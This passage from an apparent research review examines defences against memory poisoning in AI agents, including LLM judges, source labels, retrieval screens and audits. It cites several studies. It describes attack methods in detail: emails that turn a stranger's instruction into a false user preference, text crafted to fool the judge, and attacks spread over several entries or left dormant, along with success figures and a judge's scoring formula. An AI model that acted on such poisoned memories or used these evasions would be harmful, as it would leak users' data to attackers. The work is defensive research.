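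Only a judge that sees the original passage can compare the supplier's words with the candidate and reject the entry for misattributing them. It can do this without deciding whether the supplier is honest. However, the attacker can now write text aimed at the judge as well as the extraction model. They might imitate the judge's instructions, as the Bedrock attack did with a summarizing prompt, or claim that the accounts department has already approved the change. Extraction would often have dropped such text, but a developer can't restore the evidence in the passage without restoring this text too.

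The developer can limit the damage by giving the judge only the sentences around the claim and accepting only a verdict from a fixed list. The judge that Gao and colleagues tested also writes a short reason for its verdict. That reason could carry hostile instructions to any other model that reads it, much as the output of ChatGPT's isolated browsing model did.

A judge that gets only scores and metadata, like AM-Sentry's second judge, is the hardest to manipulate, but it can't assess the claim itself. It could still be manipulated if the metadata includes display names or subject lines, because senders choose these and an attacker can put instructions in them.

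Two other designs fall between these four. In the first, the software shows the judge the candidate next to the user's own messages, so the judge could see that the user never mentioned forwarding invoices. But a flight time from an airline's email would fail the same comparison. In the second, a model first rewrites each candidate as a neutral statement, such as "An email from a supplier states that the user wants invoices forwarded". This corrects the misattribution only if the rewriting model knows the source, and that model also has to read the attacker's text.

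### Who sets the source label

A label is useful evidence only if it is more reliable than the text it describes. At the end of a session, the software usually has a record of where everything came from. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, stores the user's request, the assistant's messages, the tool calls and their results as distinct parts of each session's record. The extraction model then reads the material in one call and returns a list of facts. After that, the software can find out which part a fact came from only by prompting the model, whose answer is a guess. That guess is more likely to be wrong when a supplier's claim now reads like a user's preference.

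AM-Sentry's four-score policy can fail when the judge misidentifies a memory's origin. In Torres and colleagues' protocol, the judge receives only the candidate memory and must score the origin itself. The software would normally reject an instruction from an untrusted sender. But if that instruction has become a statement about what the user wants, the judge may score its origin as the user. The vulnerability score then falls to zero, so the formula treats the most dangerous type of entry as harmless.

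The risk depends on the memory system, because the same judge can have different evidence in different systems. Letta saves whole interactions, so its candidate memories may still contain the sender's address, while Mem0 saves extracted facts. Torres and colleagues found that the four-score policy was more permissive with A-Mem and MemoryOS, and attributed this to how those systems structure memories.

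Software can assign the label itself if it runs the extraction model separately on each source. Every fact extracted from the supplier's email is then labelled as email, however the model words it. This takes more model calls, and the extraction model loses context it may need to interpret a short reply. Giving every fact from a session the label of the least trusted source in it would take fewer calls, but after a user opened one web page, the software would treat everything she said about herself in that session as untrusted.

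Xu and colleagues link individual claims to their sources instead. Before the agent uses a tool, their software looks for a recorded pointer from the memory to its source. If it finds none, it matches concrete details in the memory, such as web addresses, accounts and file names, against possible sources. When several sources match, it keeps all of them and applies the lowest level of trust. Matching would work well for the invoice entry, because the address appears only in the supplier's email and the extraction model has to preserve it for the attack to work. But a false claim about the user's taste in music contains no such detail to match.

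The label also has to describe the content rather than the program that delivered it. A trustworthy mail program can still deliver a stranger's email. Xu and colleagues therefore give a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything the tool read.

Labels can also be lost over time. If the agent forwards an invoice because of the false preference, the record of that session goes into memory too, and the extraction model may write a new entry about how the user's invoices are handled. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and count it separately from the survival of the original entry. Their benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the session record so that the software doesn't copy old entries into new ones, but poisoned content can still return through the record of the agent's actions. A judge would then see an entry based on those actions, with no sign that a stranger was involved,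 unless the software passed the old label on.

### Evidence on the judge's input

The best test would run one judge on the same surviving candidates and change only the other information it receives. None of the studies discussed here does this, although several come close.

Gao and colleagues gave their judge the candidate, its source label and a shortened summary of the existing memory. Their other write-time defences could use the same three kinds of information, so differences in the results reflect the methods rather than the inputs. Gao and colleagues did not run the judge without the label.

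Their main test would also have made source labels look more helpful than they usually are. Genuine background memories had their own source label, "context", while every poisoned entry came from the user, a tool or another agent, so a judge could have scored well by distrusting everything not labelled "context". In ordinary use, genuine and poisoned entries often arrive through the same channel.

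Torres and colleagues provide a rough comparison at a later stage, when AM-Sentry screens memories that the agent has retrieved. AM-Sentry receives notes on each memory's trust, risk and type after the four-score policy, but has to infer these from the text after the yes-or-no policy. The two combinations stopped attacks about equally well, although the four-score policy had generally let fewer attacks into memory on the more capable models. The notes gave AM-Sentry no obvious advantage. This is only weak evidence about labels set by software, because a model wrote the notes.

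What a judge checks for can matter more than how much of the original it reads. Torres and colleagues also ran their attack emails through two detectors of injected instructions. DataFilter caught none. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, caught 85 per cent of the emails that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests, even though it had the whole email, including the sender. AM-Sentry's checklist worked from candidate memories and still stopped about 85 per cent of the polite emails on three of the four models. The checklist covered what an entry could lead to, while PromptArmor looked for injected commands, which those emails hardly contained.

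Context may also prevent false alarms. In Bhowmik's tests on ordinary conversations, the screen that read whole messages rejected a smaller share than the check that read only the short extracted text. The two worked at different stages, so their inputs may not explain the whole difference.

The clearest contrast between checking a memory's source and checking its content comes from cleaning up after an attack. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, compares seven ways to recover a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that examined only the content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. These detectors look for injected commands and leaked secrets, so a judge that checked for more than these might have done better. The result also favours a feature of the format the paper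 proposes.

Source labels failed in one case, when a hostile instruction was embedded in an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure could remove the instruction and keep the rest. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. For a judge that checks memories as they are written, a label would do harm here because it marks the whole entry as trusted.

A developer could settle much of this with a small experiment. They would show the poisoned and honest candidates that survive extraction to the same judge in all four designs. Some of the poisoned passages would need to be written to manipulate the judge, since otherwise showing it the original passage would appear to have only advantages.

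### Records that become harmful later

A judge that has the original passage and a correct label still has to decide before anyone uses the memory. Gao and colleagues built their benchmark around this limit. In one example, an attacker makes three statements on separate occasions: a company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address. Each statement is unremarkable, but an agent that later retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker. In another, an entry tells the agent to copy an outside auditor on the month-end report and has no effect until someone asks for that report.

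Gao and colleagues traced poisoned entries through storage, retrieval and the final answer to find out where such attacks fail. When the agent had retrieved everything the attack needed, they ran the same request again with the poisoned entries removed. These figures cover only those cases.

| Attack | Answers that followed the attacker | After removal of the poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful entry | 37.4% | 1.1% |
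| Content spread over several entries | 86.2% | 1.8% |
| Dormant entry | 53.9% | 3.0% |

The removal test shows that the entries caused the bad answers. Spread content was the most dangerous when the agent retrieved all its fragments together, but it often did not. With write-time defences running, the agent had stored all the fragments but failed to retrieve them together in 39 per cent of spread attacks. The software fetched only three entries per request, and without a defence, the success rate rose steeply when it fetched more. Attacks also succeeded less often when the memory was larger. On Mem0 with GPT-5 and embedding-only search, the success rate fell from 38 per cent with 50 earlier records in the store to 8 per cent with 500.

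These attacks are also harder to build. Many of the spread cases that human reviewers sent back for repair had fragments that were plausible on their own but did not produce the intended effect together. The scoring counts matching words and may make attacks look somewhat more successful than they were. In a check, human readers considered about a quarter of the answers it classed as poisoned to be ambiguous.

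Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time defences have a structural blind spot for both spread and dormant attacks. The evidence is good for spread attacks. A filter that rejected each harmless-looking fragment would also have to reject a great deal of honest information. The results are less clear for dormant entries. Across all the write-time defences, 47 per cent of dormant entries were stored, were retrieved and affected the answer, compared with 26 per cent of single harmful entries. But the language-model judge prevented about three quarters of otherwise successful attacks of either kind.

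The judge probably does better on dormant entries because they often state their own trigger. It can notice that an entry would send a month-end report to an outsider without knowing when the user will ask for the report. A rule that looks for contradictions has nothing to compare such an entry with, and it did worse than the judge on dormant entries in tests. The judge has more trouble when neither the trigger nor the harm is visible in the text.

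### A judge with the whole memory store

A judge that could read every stored entry would have evidence that the extraction model may have lacked, since the current conversation need not contain any of it. This would help most against spread attacks. The judge can't recognize the first fragment as part of an attack, but the attack is complete only when the last fragment arrives, and by then the others are in the store. If the judge connects the new address with the earlier remarks about a faster system, it can stop the attack by rejecting the entry with the address. Gao and colleagues' judge had only a shortened summary of memory, which may have left out the earlier fragments, so their results probably understate what a better-informed judge could do.

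With source labels as well, the judge could notice that one outside sender had supplied all three statements. Reading the whole store for every candidate would be slow and expensive, so the software would fetch only related entries, as Mem0 does before extraction. An attacker could respond by wording the fragments so differently that the search doesn't return them together. But the attack also depends on the agent retrieving them together later, so wording them differently could weaken it.

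Access to the store reveals contradictions, but not which side is right. The consistency rule that Gao and colleagues tested compares each candidate with trusted entries and computes a risk score:

risk = 0.45 × overlap in wording + 0.35 × mismatch in details such as addresses + 0.20 × words such as "update" or "replace"

The rule rejects any update that scores above 0.58. A colleague's change of address can score as high as 1.0, whether it is real or false. In the main test, the software wrote the genuine background straight into memory without applying the rule, so the rule's small effect on ordinary accuracy doesn't show how many honest updates it would block. A language model could weigh the conflict between the old and new addresses more carefully, but the store contains no evidence of whether the colleague had really moved.

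Comparing new memories with the store can also help the attacker. If the false address gets into memory first, the correct one will contradict it, and a judge that trusts the store may reject the correction. Several poisoned entries that support one another would look like independent confirmation. Outsiders have also written part of the store, so a judge that reads more of it is exposed to more of their wording.

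A developer could audit the store later, once there is more evidence. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that looks for the memories that caused an observed harmful action, so the agent has already done some damage by the time the audit starts. The method also needs a log of what the agent retrieved, and it becomes less effective when many poisoned entries reinforce one another.

Only a check at retrieval can use the user's actual request and the entries the agent is about to combine. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen checks whether each memory is relevant to the request, contains a directive, contradicts trusted information, or contains an outsider's claim that can't be verified. The screen seemed to make up for much of the checklist's failure on Llama, but part of the result came from Llama itself, which acted on poisoned memories less often than the other models even without a defence. Torres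 and colleagues describe the screen as evaluating each retrieved memory in turn, so a version that considered them together might do better against attacks spread across several memories.
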